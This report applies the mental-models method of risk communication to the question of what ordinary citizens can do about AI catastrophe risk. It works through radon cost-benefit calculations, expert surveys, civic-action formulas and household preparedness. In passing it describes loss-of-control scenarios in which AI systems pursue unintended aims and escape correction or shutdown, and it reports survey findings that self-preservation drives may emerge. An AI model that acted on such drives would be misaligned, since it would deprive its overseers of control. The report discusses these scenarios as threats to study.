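# What Decisions Ordinary Citizens Face About AI Catastrophe Risk

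## The mental-models method and what counts as AI catastrophe

Risk communication is the exchange of information that helps people make a good decision about a possible harm, such as a leaflet on a vaccine's side effects or a flood map that a family consults before buying a house. The mental-models method is a procedure for designing such messages. A mental model here is a person's working picture of how a danger comes about, including where it originates, what makes it worse and what would stop it. Researchers compare what specialists know about a hazard with what lay people believe about it, then write a message that supplies what readers lack for the decision at hand.

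A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models method in the early 1990s, and researchers have since used it for dozens of hazards, including storm surges, breast cancer, pandemic disease and industrial accidents. The method could also be applied to advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build AI warn that it could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control, while other specialists think those warnings are far-fetched. A member of the public who follows the dispute may reasonably wonder what they can do about the risk.

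### The five steps

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), describes the method in five steps. They write for scientists who have tried to correct misconceptions, had little success, and blamed the public's ignorance. They argue that these scientists had often never found out what people needed to know.

The work therefore begins with the intended readers. Researchers ask them what they want and what options they have, then ask scientists what they know that bears on those options, and go back and forth between the two groups until they have picked out the relevant science. This step presupposes a decision-maker, somebody who prefers some outcomes to others and can do at least two different things. For example, radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into buildings and can cause lung cancer. A geologist could tell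 a homeowner which rocks give it off and how fast it decays, but a leaflet for homeowners should include only the facts that could change what they do. Nobody can pick those out without knowing what the homeowners could do.

Next, the researchers arrange the science in an influence diagram, a chart of the factors that affect the outcome. For example, an arrow runs from age to severe COVID-19 because knowing a patient's age should change the prediction of how ill they will get. A simple diagram for radon might run from gas in the soil, through cracks in the foundation, to the concentration indoors and then to lung cancer, with another arrow for a ventilation system that lowers the concentration. Morgan and Fischhoff call the finished diagram the expert mental model. It usually combines knowledge from several disciplines, since few scientists know everything relevant to another person's choice.

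The third step is a set of open-ended interviews with members of the audience. The interviewers follow the expert diagram but let people talk in their own terms, and the answers almost always include surprises. Homeowners can readily fix a radon problem, but people in the radon interviews assumed that the gas was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic waste at sites in the US government's Superfund cleanup programme. This mistake affects the decision to test, because someone who believes a house is permanently contaminated would expect a bad result to bring distress and no remedy. Ann Bostrom, one of the method's developers, describes a related error in *Risk Perceptions* (1997). Most people's radon exposure comes from the soil under their house, but some people think that exposure comes mainly from mining or industrial waste. A reader who believes this and has no mine nearby would stop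 reading the leaflet.

In the fourth step, the researchers compare what they heard with the expert diagram and may have to correct either one. For example, food-safety specialists in Kenya had been promoting a chemical dip for poultry carcasses that could cut foodborne illness. They did not know until the interviews that consumers feared the chemicals and so did not want treated birds. Researchers add a factor like that to the expert model. When lay people are the ones missing something, the researchers look for ways to connect the missing science to what people already think.

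In the last step, the researchers draft, test and revise the message. The simplest test is to have people from the audience think aloud as they read the draft, so that the researchers learn where readers stumble, misread a phrase or look for something that is not there. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three brochures about indoor radon by combining thinking aloud with problem-solving tasks and a true-false quiz that let readers express doubt about their answers. The problem-solving tasks matter because a reader can repeat a fact about radon without knowing what to do with it.

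Morgan and Fischhoff insist that the aim is to inform decisions, not to steer them. A reader who takes in the whole message and then decides to do nothing may have used it well. They also think this approach makes the agencies that send the messages less open to the charge of spinning facts to support a policy. Bostrom cautions that making a risk look more severe without explaining how people can control it may cause undue worry. Radon leaflets can easily avoid this because the remedy can be explained in a paragraph.

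### What counts as AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe means harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. The term excludes fraud, biased software and lost jobs, however much damage they do. Catastrophe could happen in three main ways. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to build weapons they could not have built without it, such as a pathogen designed to spread. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The third is concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain permanent control over everyone else.

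Lists of this kind vary. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, lists four causes, including competitive pressure between companies or states and failures inside organisations. These two are perhaps better understood as conditions that make the three routes more likely. A laboratory racing its competitors has less time to check whether it can control what it has built, and one with poor security may let a dangerous system be stolen.

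The word "catastrophe" also covers very different amounts of harm in different studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. By that standard, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that nobody takes further precautions. Readers can infer little from this figure about the chance of mass death or extinction, because a cyberattack that killed no one could meet the standard if it caused enough financial loss.

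### How far experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists who disagree widely about the probability of an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

The disagreement extends beyond a few outspoken people. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Kauk examined the 1,321 answers to one question, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Many researchers were both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers thought good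 outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, while between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged the headlines about the 5% figure. AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

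More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. By 2050, the estimates were 1% and 5%. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI will advance. The forecasters also disagreed about how governments would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a catastrophe of this size occurred.

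Different ideas of what AI is underlie the numbers. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a tool that its owners can control, while people in the other expect advanced systems to behave like agents that their owners can't control. Thirty-five per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. While 43% thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have held both views. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, though the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about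 one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the percentages are rough.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a sceptic's case in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Many extinction scenarios depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until people can no longer follow. Klainerman grants that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but toward objectives that people have set. He draws a comparison with biologists, who after seventy years can make many of the components of life from ordinary chemicals but still cannot assemble a living cell. He expects the major advances in AI to remain human work for the foreseeable future. In July 2026, though, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*,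 a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with a real risk that capabilities outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. Outsiders can at least seek evidence on this dispute by asking how much of the research AI now does. Klainerman's argument also largely does not apply to two of the three routes, because neither an engineered plague nor a seizure of power needs a machine that redesigns itself.

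The public heard the more alarming end of this range in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported one insider's estimate for the next decade. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

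People who ask a chatbot instead will probably get less alarming and more uniform answers. Kauk asked 241 language models to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the estimates are independent judgments and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

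Such a wide range of expert opinion is a problem for the mental-models method. Researchers could call it a mistake to think that radon stays in a house permanently, because the experts agreed that it does not. But a third of Field's respondents think that somebody can always shut down an AI, and many others fear the opposite, so neither alarm nor doubt shows that a citizen is ill-informed.

### Ordinary citizens

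In this report, an ordinary citizen is an adult who does not work for an AI developer or in AI policy. The term includes people who fear extinction and people who think the idea absurd, as well as supporters and opponents of regulation. It excludes people whose jobs give them direct influence over the risk. An engineer at an AI company who objects to a system can, unlike a nurse or a bus driver with the same opinion, decline to work on it, raise the objection inside the firm, or resign and publicly explain why. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two companies of racing toward self-improving AI at the risk of human extinction, in a thread that, according to Klainerman, drew more than 170 million views within days.

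The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted saw the same imbalance. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility in that study meant partly an obligation to act and partly the capability to do so, so on this view the people most exposed are poorly placed to reduce the danger themselves.

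With radon, the same person owns the house, breathes the air, decides whether to test and benefits from the repair. Fixing the leak is a protective action, meaning one that lowers the harm to the person who takes it. Most of what a citizen could do about AI catastrophe is civic action, which can lower the hazard only by changing what governments or companies do. The mental-models method can also be used for choices that people make together. Morgan and Fischhoff mention that authorities in British Columbia used it to help foresters and residents plan prescribed burns, which are fires set deliberately to clear fuel from a forest. But those residents were dealing with a specific forest and a specific group of planners.

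The mental-models method starts from a decision, and citizens face several that could be relevant here. A citizen could stock a pantry, vote for one candidate over another, back or oppose a law, write to a legislator, cancel a chatbot subscription, change careers or give money away. Whether knowing more about AI catastrophe should change any of these decisions depends on how, and how much, the decision could affect the hazard.

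## When a person faces a decision about a hazard

A person faces a decision about a hazard when they have at least two options, the options differ in consequences they care about, and some fact could change which option they should choose. Likewise, a fact belongs in a radon leaflet if it could change what the reader should do.

Any of the conditions can be missing even when the danger is real. An airline passenger in violent turbulence has nothing left to choose after fastening the seat belt. A homeowner comparing two radon contractors with the same price, guarantee and record has two options but no reason to prefer either. A home seller whose buyer insists on a radon system will install one whatever a test shows.

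Most homeowners who have just heard of radon face a decision about whether to test their house. The two options differ in cost and cancer risk, and the test result could change whether they pay for a repair. Official figures allow a rough estimate of how much that result is worth.

### The radon decision in numbers

Laboratories report radon in picocuries per litre of air (pCi/L), a measure of radioactivity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends fixing a home at 4 pCi/L or more, which it calls the action level. According to EPA's *Health Risk of Radon*, lung cancer from lifetime exposure at that level would kill about 7 in 1,000 people who have never smoked and about 62 in 1,000 smokers. CDC's *Testing for Radon in Your Home* explains that testing is the only way to find out whether a particular home has high levels, so people can't rely on their neighbours' results.

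About one US home in 15 has radon above the action level, according to *Analysis of Benefits and Costs of Radon Reduction Strategies* (Krop, Bowles and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that testing costs $169, including the tests after a repair. Installing a pipe and fan to draw the gas out from under the house costs $1,826, and running the system costs $206 a year. The one-in-15 figure comes from a 1991 survey, and the costs are 1990s data adjusted for inflation. The installation price still looks about right, since the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Radon Mitigation* page, revised in February 2026, gives an average of $1,000 to $2,000. Most of the expense comes after installation, and the total is about $20,550 over the 74 years that Krop and colleagues assume the system lasts, with a new fan every decade and one new warning device.

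The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. To calculate it for a radon test, suppose that someone who has never smoked will live alone in one house for life. The house has a 1 in 15 chance of a radon level of exactly 4 pCi/L, and otherwise the level is too low for a repair to help. Krop and colleagues assume that a repair lowers the level to 1 pCi/L and that risk rises in proportion to exposure, so repairing a high-radon house removes three-quarters of the danger. They value an avoided death at $11.18 million, an EPA figure that reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

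A repair in a high-radon house is then worth 7/1,000 × 3/4 × $11.18 million, or about $58,700. Subtracting the cost leaves a gain of about $38,150. The owner does not know whether the house is one of the high ones, though, so each option has to be averaged over the 15 possible houses. Here are the results for the never-smoker and for a smoker in the same position:

| Option | Never smoked | Smoker |
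|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Install a system without testing | −$16,600 | +$14,100 |
| Test, and install only if the level is high | +$2,400 | +$33,100 |

Without a test, the never-smoker does best to do nothing, and the smoker does best to install a system. Testing improves on those choices by about $2,500 for the never-smoker, before subtracting the test's $169 price, and by about $19,200 for the smoker. It leads the never-smoker to make a repair they would otherwise have skipped, and it usually spares the smoker a pointless one. In both cases the test is valuable only because it changes what the person does, so learning something that wouldn't affect the decision, such as that radon is colourless, would be worth nothing.

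For smokers, whether installing without testing is better than doing nothing depends on the risk estimate. EPA's older table puts smokers' lifetime risk at the average indoor level at 20 in 1,000. Using newer data on smoking and mortality, Krop and colleagues estimate about 11 in 1,000 for people who have ever smoked. If the risk at 4 pCi/L is lower in the same proportion, installing without testing becomes slightly worse than doing nothing. Testing first is still the best option, and it remains so if future costs and benefits are discounted by 2% a year, as they are in the EPA analysis.

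A test is worth more where high radon levels are common. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989), a study of New Jersey homeowners, cites expert estimates that roughly 30% of houses in the north of the state exceeded the action level. At that rate, the test would be worth more than $11,000 to the never-smoker. In *Analysis of Local Decisions Using Hierarchical Modeling* (1999), Gelman, Krantz and colleagues worked out which regions and types of house would benefit most from testing and repair. They estimated that targeting houses this way would save as many lives as the official recommendations for about 40% less money.

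Some people can reasonably decline to test. On the assumptions above, someone who has never smoked and values preventing a death at less than about $4.4 million would do better not to.

### Protective actions

A short formula gives the value of a protective action such as fixing a radon leak:

net benefit = p × r × L − c

Here p is the chance of the harm if the person does nothing, r is the share of the loss that the action prevents, L is the loss to that person, and c is the cost of the action. For the never-smoker in a high-radon house, p is 7 in 1,000, r is three-quarters, L is $11.18 million, and c is $20,550.

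Radon is unusually tractable because r is so high. Some mitigation systems cut the level by up to 99%, according to EPA's *How much can a radon mitigation system cost?*. The homeowners who told interviewers that radon contaminates a house permanently had in effect set r at zero. In fact, half of any quantity of radon decays in less than four days, so the level drops soon after the supply from the soil stops. Knowing this could change the decision of a homeowner who thinks the contamination is permanent, but it is no use to one who already knows that repairs work.

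When r really is close to zero, the formula gives a loss whatever the other numbers are. Suppose a household buys equipment to protect itself against an AI catastrophe that no household could survive. It loses the price of the equipment whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%, so a better estimate of that chance wouldn't make the purchase worthwhile.

An action is worth its cost only if r is greater than c / (p × L). Suppose, with invented figures, that supplies cost $500, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and L is again $11.18 million. Then r must exceed about 0.45%, so the supplies would have to save the buyer in roughly one of every 220 catastrophes. Stored food might meet this low threshold in a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, but not in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

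### Civic actions

*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* separates hazards that governments manage, such as toxic waste sites, from hazards that individuals have to deal with at home. When an agency manages a hazard itself, it usually wants nothing from citizens except acquiescence. AI catastrophe belongs mostly with the hazards that governments manage, or could manage. The formula for a civic action therefore needs different terms:

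net benefit = π × Δp × B − c

The symbol π stands for the chance that the act is decisive, meaning the collective outcome would have been different without it. Δp is how much the resulting policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, B is the value to everyone affected of avoiding the catastrophe, and c is the cost to the citizen.

The numbers in this example are invented. A citizen can spend an hour, worth $50 to them, supporting a bill. The chance that their support decides whether the bill passes is 1 in 10 million. The bill would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would kill 300 million people, and the citizen values each life at $10 million, so preventing it is worth $3 quadrillion (B). The expected benefit of the hour is 1/10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $3 quadrillion = $30,000, or $29,950 after subtracting the $50 for the hour.

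The citizen's own share of that expected benefit is a hundredth of a cent, so a person who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to spend the hour. A person who gave strangers' lives a thousandth of the weight of their own would value the benefit at about $30 and would also stay at home. The second condition is that the options differ in consequences the person cares about. Self-interest was enough to meet it in the radon case, but whether a civic action meets it depends on how much the person cares about other people.

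### When a policy could raise the risk

Δp can also be negative. A law requiring developers to test their models before release might catch a dangerous system in time. Opponents could argue that it would burden small firms most and leave a few large ones in control, or that it would push development to countries with weaker rules. If they are right, the law makes catastrophe more likely, and the hour spent supporting it does an expected $30,000 of harm.

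Suppose the citizen in the example thinks there is a 60% chance that the bill lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. Leaving the $50 aside, supporting the bill is worth 0.6 × $30,000 − 0.4 × $30,000, or $6,000. If the citizen could first find out whether the bill lowers or raises the risk, they would support or oppose it accordingly and gain $30,000 either way, so the information is worth $30,000 − $6,000, or $24,000.

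Now suppose the citizen learns instead that the danger and the bill's effect on it, good or bad, are both twice as large as they thought. Supporting the bill is now worth $12,000 instead of $6,000, but the citizen was going to support it anyway, so the information is worth nothing. People should therefore choose sides based on what they expect the bill to do to the danger, however likely they think catastrophe is.

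The size of the danger becomes relevant again once a person considers a policy's other effects. A rule that slows AI development might delay new medicines, for instance, and a person making a fuller calculation would subtract that loss. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe close to zero will then judge the policy almost entirely on its other effects, and is right to do so given that belief. Someone who takes the danger more seriously will need to compare its size with the policy's other harms.

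Uncertainty about radon is easier to live with because it does not change whether repair is worthwhile. Krop and colleagues tried three models of how radon causes cancer and found that testing two million homes would avoid between about 3,100 and 8,000 deaths. Each dollar spent returned between $7.38 and $15.27, so repair is worthwhile whichever of the three models is right. Researchers have no comparable set of estimates for AI policies, and what each policy would do is in dispute.

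### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

An expected benefit of $30,000 from an hour's work should arouse suspicion. It comes from multiplying a 1 in 100 billion chance by $3 quadrillion. If the bill's effect on the risk were a thousand times smaller, the benefit would be $30, less than the hour costs. Nobody can measure a law's effect on the risk of AI catastrophe precisely enough to rule that out. The objection is that such calculations are unreliable because an error too small to notice in one term can reverse the result.

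In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always outweigh your doubt by promising more. A rule that requires you to hand over the wallet is flawed, and critics suspect that arguments rely on the same rule when they use the size of a possible extinction to justify almost any demand on people's time or money.

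The usual reply is that collective action ordinarily involves small probabilities. One vote is unlikely to decide an election because millions of people share the decision, and past results can be used to estimate the chance. If ten million people who want the same outcome all stay at home because each of them is unlikely to matter, they can lose an outcome they could have secured together. Public health programmes rely on similar arithmetic. Krop and colleagues' main estimate is that testing two million homes and repairing most of those with high readings avoids about 5,100 deaths, or one for every 390 homes tested. The programme is worth having even though nearly every household that tests gets no medical benefit.

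This reply works well for π but less well for Δp. The radon estimates are credible because epidemiologists have followed tens of thousands of miners and counted who died of lung cancer. No one has a comparable record of AI catastrophes under different laws from which to estimate Δp. Many experts consider a catastrophe fairly likely, but that doesn't help, because a danger can be large even if a policy does nothing to reduce it. The civic formula is therefore a poor way to value an hour of someone's time. It is more useful for finding the number on which the choice depends, which in the example is Δp.

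### Three classes of decision

The information people need depends on the kind of decision they face. In a 2014 paper on communicating scientific uncertainty, Fischhoff and his colleague Alex Davis divided decisions into three classes: whether it is time to act, which of several fixed options is best, and what options are possible. Carnegie Mellon University's examples are a person deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a patient choosing between medical treatments, and people learning how something works so they can create their own options.

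When deciding whether to act now, a person knows what the action is and waits for a signal to take it, such as the radon action level. Where to set that level depends partly on values. The World Health Organization recommends 2.7 pCi/L instead of EPA's 4. Krop and colleagues found that the lower threshold would avoid more deaths and raise the total net benefit, but achieve less per dollar.

People deciding what to do about a hazard need to know its probability, and they may guess badly if nobody tells them. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005, when public health experts were worried about bird flu. Most of them saw around a 10% chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Technology experts asked the same question gave higher figures, probably because they saw the health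 experts' concern and assumed the probability was high. A 10% chance was reason enough for concern because the health experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it.

A person choosing among fixed options needs to compare them. For example, a patient choosing a treatment needs to know how the treatments differ in their effects, side effects and cost, and how sure the doctors are of each. Similarly, a voter can't distinguish two candidates by the overall probability of AI catastrophe, but might be able to by what each would do about it.

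To find out what is possible, people need to understand how the hazard works and where someone could intervene. An influence diagram helps because each arrow marks a place where an action might change the outcome. People do not need a technical education to use one. According to the same essay, a decision-maker can understand the gist of an uncertainty about the oceans without taking a course in ecology. Similarly, a citizen could learn that governments can require safety tests without learning how engineers train a model.

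In discussing where communication should begin, *Accentuate the Relevant* (1997) distinguishes people who must soon make a well-defined choice from people who are still "trying to understand what choices are even possible". For the second group, the three-part test has to cover the options that exist, including those the person has not heard of. Otherwise anyone who knew of no remedy would seem to face no decision, and nobody would have a reason to tell them that a remedy exists.

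The New Jersey homeowners are an example of people who received general facts but little help with their options. In 1986 researchers surveyed 141 people who had tested their homes and found more than 4 pCi/L of radon. On average they answered 85% of the questions on a radon quiz correctly, and many of those interviewed kept a file of newspaper cuttings and letters about it. Yet knowing more did not improve their decisions, and the radon level in the basement was only weakly related to whether they had started a repair (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). Many of the 16 people interviewed at home could make little sense of their test results and wanted someone to tell them what to do. Radon was a new problem then, and homeowners had trouble finding details of repair methods and of firms that could carry them out.

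These were well-educated volunteers who had already tested twice, so other homeowners probably understood less. A citizen who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has less information than they did. The warning is like a hurricane forecast without an evacuation route, and the citizen still has to find out what acting on it would involve.

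## Protecting oneself and one's household

Many governments already advise households to prepare for emergencies, and the supplies they recommend are the nearest thing to a home safety kit for AI risks. In March 2025 the European Commission recommended that people in the EU keep enough food, water and other essentials to manage alone for 72 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). Several member states already had their own guidelines, covering different lengths of time (Euronews, 2025). In late 2024 Sweden's civil defence agency sent every household a new edition of the brochure *In Case of Crisis or War*, which advises people to be able to get by for at least a week. The recommended supplies include water, food that keeps without a fridge, warm clothing, a battery radio and cash. The EU strategy is not specific to AI, but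 Reuters reported that it covers cyberattacks as well as natural disasters and armed aggression.

New Zealand surveys its residents every year about whether they follow such advice. The National Emergency Management Agency's *When disaster strikes, will your household have a plan?* (2026) reports that 89% thought it important for their household to be self-sufficient for several days after a large emergency, but more than half had done nothing to prepare in the past year. Some of them may have stocked up earlier, so the share with no supplies is probably lower. Respondents named cost as the biggest barrier. The agency's director general said the most useful preparation is a plan, which is free. However, only 40% of respondents regularly discussed emergencies at home.

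### What each precaution could prevent

A household's options depend on what goes wrong. Nobody has measured the share of the loss that each precaution would prevent, so the entries here are rough judgments:

| Outcome | What a household could do | Share of its loss prevented | Does AI change the usual advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, water or card payments fail for days | Store food, water, medicine and cash | Most | Slightly, because outages might last longer |
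| Criminals break into accounts or devices | Update software, back up files, secure logins | Much of it | Slightly, because AI can imitate relatives' voices |
| An engineered pandemic | Store respirators and several weeks of food | Some, if the warning comes in time | Yes, toward larger stocks bought earlier |
| A wider collapse of services and order | Build a shelter or move away | Little for most people, at great cost | No |
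| Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nothing known | None | No |

AI could make power and water failures more likely. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. If these warnings are right, stored water is a better purchase than it used to be, but the shopping list hardly changes, because a family without electricity needs the same things whether a hacker or a storm caused the outage.

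The outage might last longer, though, because an attack on many utilities at once could leave no repair crews to spare, whereas after a storm crews can come from regions that escaped it. That is a reason to prefer Sweden's week to the EU's three days. Even so, experts cited in *'Be prepared for everything'* (Santucci and Yancey-Bragg, 2026) thought that people don't necessarily need bunkers or months of supplies, but that an emergency stash of essentials is always a good idea. Such a stash is most useful in emergencies much smaller than an AI catastrophe.

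In a pandemic, the value of supplies depends on how early the warning comes. In *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism*, Fischhoff describes how a sponsor asked his team to design the perfect boil-water notice for cryptosporidium, a waterborne parasite that had made about 400,000 people ill in Milwaukee and killed about 100. The team modelled a typical outbreak in which everyone received the notice, believed it and boiled the water properly. They found that the notice had no effect, because the tests then in use would have detected the parasite only after it had done its damage. Fischhoff concluded that the money should go to better tests, or to land-use practices that keep the parasite out of the water. He also thought that people with weak immune systems should routinely get bottled water, which protects them even without a warning.

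An engineered pathogen could also spread for some time before anyone noticed it, and until then people would have no reason to wear the respirators they had stored. After a warning, a household could do more. An N95 respirator's filter stops at least 95% of the fine particles used to test it, although a poor fit lets air leak around the edges. A family with several weeks of food could avoid shops while the disease spreads fastest. A retired couple could stay at home more easily than a nurse or a bus driver, and all of them would depend on other people to keep the water and electricity running.

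AI changes the usual emergency advice most for pandemics. That advice includes storing three days of food, which suits a storm better than a pandemic. Many people who looked for masks in early 2020 found that the shops had sold out, so someone who thinks that AI will help people make pathogens has a reason to buy respirators before an outbreak.

Shelters and remote homes might protect their owners from a wider collapse, but they cost far more than supplies. In the last section's example, $500 of supplies were worth buying if they saved the buyer in about one of every 220 catastrophes. On the same assumptions, a $100,000 shelter would have to save its owner in about nine out of ten. A shelter is unlikely to do that because some of the catastrophes are extinctions. Moving to the countryside may cost less, but it can take a person away from work, relatives and a hospital even if no catastrophe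 happens.

No household precaution is known to protect against extinction or permanent loss of control. Stored supplies would not give a household any influence over AI systems that people could no longer correct. Leaving the country might help if a small group seized power in one state, but not if its control extended everywhere.

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) states that outcomes unaffected by a choice should not influence the choice. Fear of extinction is therefore no reason to stock a pantry. The reason has to come from emergencies that people can survive. Two people who agree about those emergencies have the same reason to stock a pantry, even if one expects extinction and the other thinks the idea absurd.

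### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, protects bank logins, private messages and much else online. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The warning was alarming, but the public could do very little about it. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

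The statement followed a week of mixed messages. On November 30 Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency and two other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found problems with some cryptography in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who tried to calm people: "People don't need to hoard food."

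Institutions made nearly all the decisions. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The NSA wrote its technical guidance mainly for operators of the most sensitive government networks and their contractors, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027. Bank customers could not speed up their bank's upgrade. In *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption*, Skinner quotes Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that people with an up-to-date browser had nothing to worry about if their bank had done its job. The cryptographer Chenkai Weng pointed out that nothing seemed to force companies to upgrade.

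In *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise*, Scribner (2026) recommended automatic updates, two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), backups, and a family code word in case a caller uses AI to imitate a relative. These are sensible precautions against ordinary theft and fraud, but only the updates directly address weaknesses in encryption, because they deliver new encryption once companies have written it. An old phone or router that no longer receives updates will never get that protection, so its owner has to decide whether to replace it.

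A few people had more at stake. Attackers can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them years later, so one of Skinner's experts advised readers to stop emailing scans of passports and tax returns. Cryptocurrency owners had to decide whether to sell without knowing whether the weaknesses affected their coins. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that the government would not identify the broken encryption and that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to rely on "analysis and breadcrumbs".

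Most households, though, had little use for the missing details. A bank's engineers would act differently if they knew which algorithm was weak, but its customers would install the same updates either way. The alarm created a more immediate danger, because scammers could now call people about an "urgent security upgrade" or offer to move their savings somewhere safe. The best response to such a call is to hang up and call the number on the back of the bank card.

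### Civil defence against nuclear war

During the Cold War, governments asked households to prepare for a nuclear war that could have killed most of their members. In *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that went on sale in 1980, the British government told people to store food and water for 14 days, stay at home during an attack, and make a refuge in an inner room, for example by leaning doors against a wall and piling bags of earth on top. American schoolchildren in the 1950s watched *Duck and Cover*, a film that taught them to shelter under their desks when they saw the flash.

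Critics thought this advice gave false reassurance. The historian E. P. Thompson answered the British booklet with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive* (1980), in which he argued that preparing people for nuclear war made it more acceptable and therefore more likely. In 1983 the British Medical Association concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb, so people who were injured despite following every instruction would probably not have found a doctor.

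Supporters of civil defence replied that it would have saved some people, and the physics supports them. Fallout radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. A family far downwind might have escaped a lethal dose by staying in a refuge for those two weeks, though a refuge would have been useless directly under the bomb.

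Even hiding under a desk can protect people who are far enough from an explosion. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, the shock wave arrived a couple of minutes after the flash and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. A teacher, Yulia Karbysheva, had told her pupils to get under their desks, and none of them was cut.

The two sides were partly talking about different people. Advice that saves families at the edge of the damage can be worth printing even if it does nothing for those at the centre, as long as it makes clear whom it can help. Respirators and stored food are similarly limited as precautions against AI catastrophe. They could save people in some pandemics, but a government that offered them as protection against AI in general would invite Thompson's objection.

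### Saving, studying and having children

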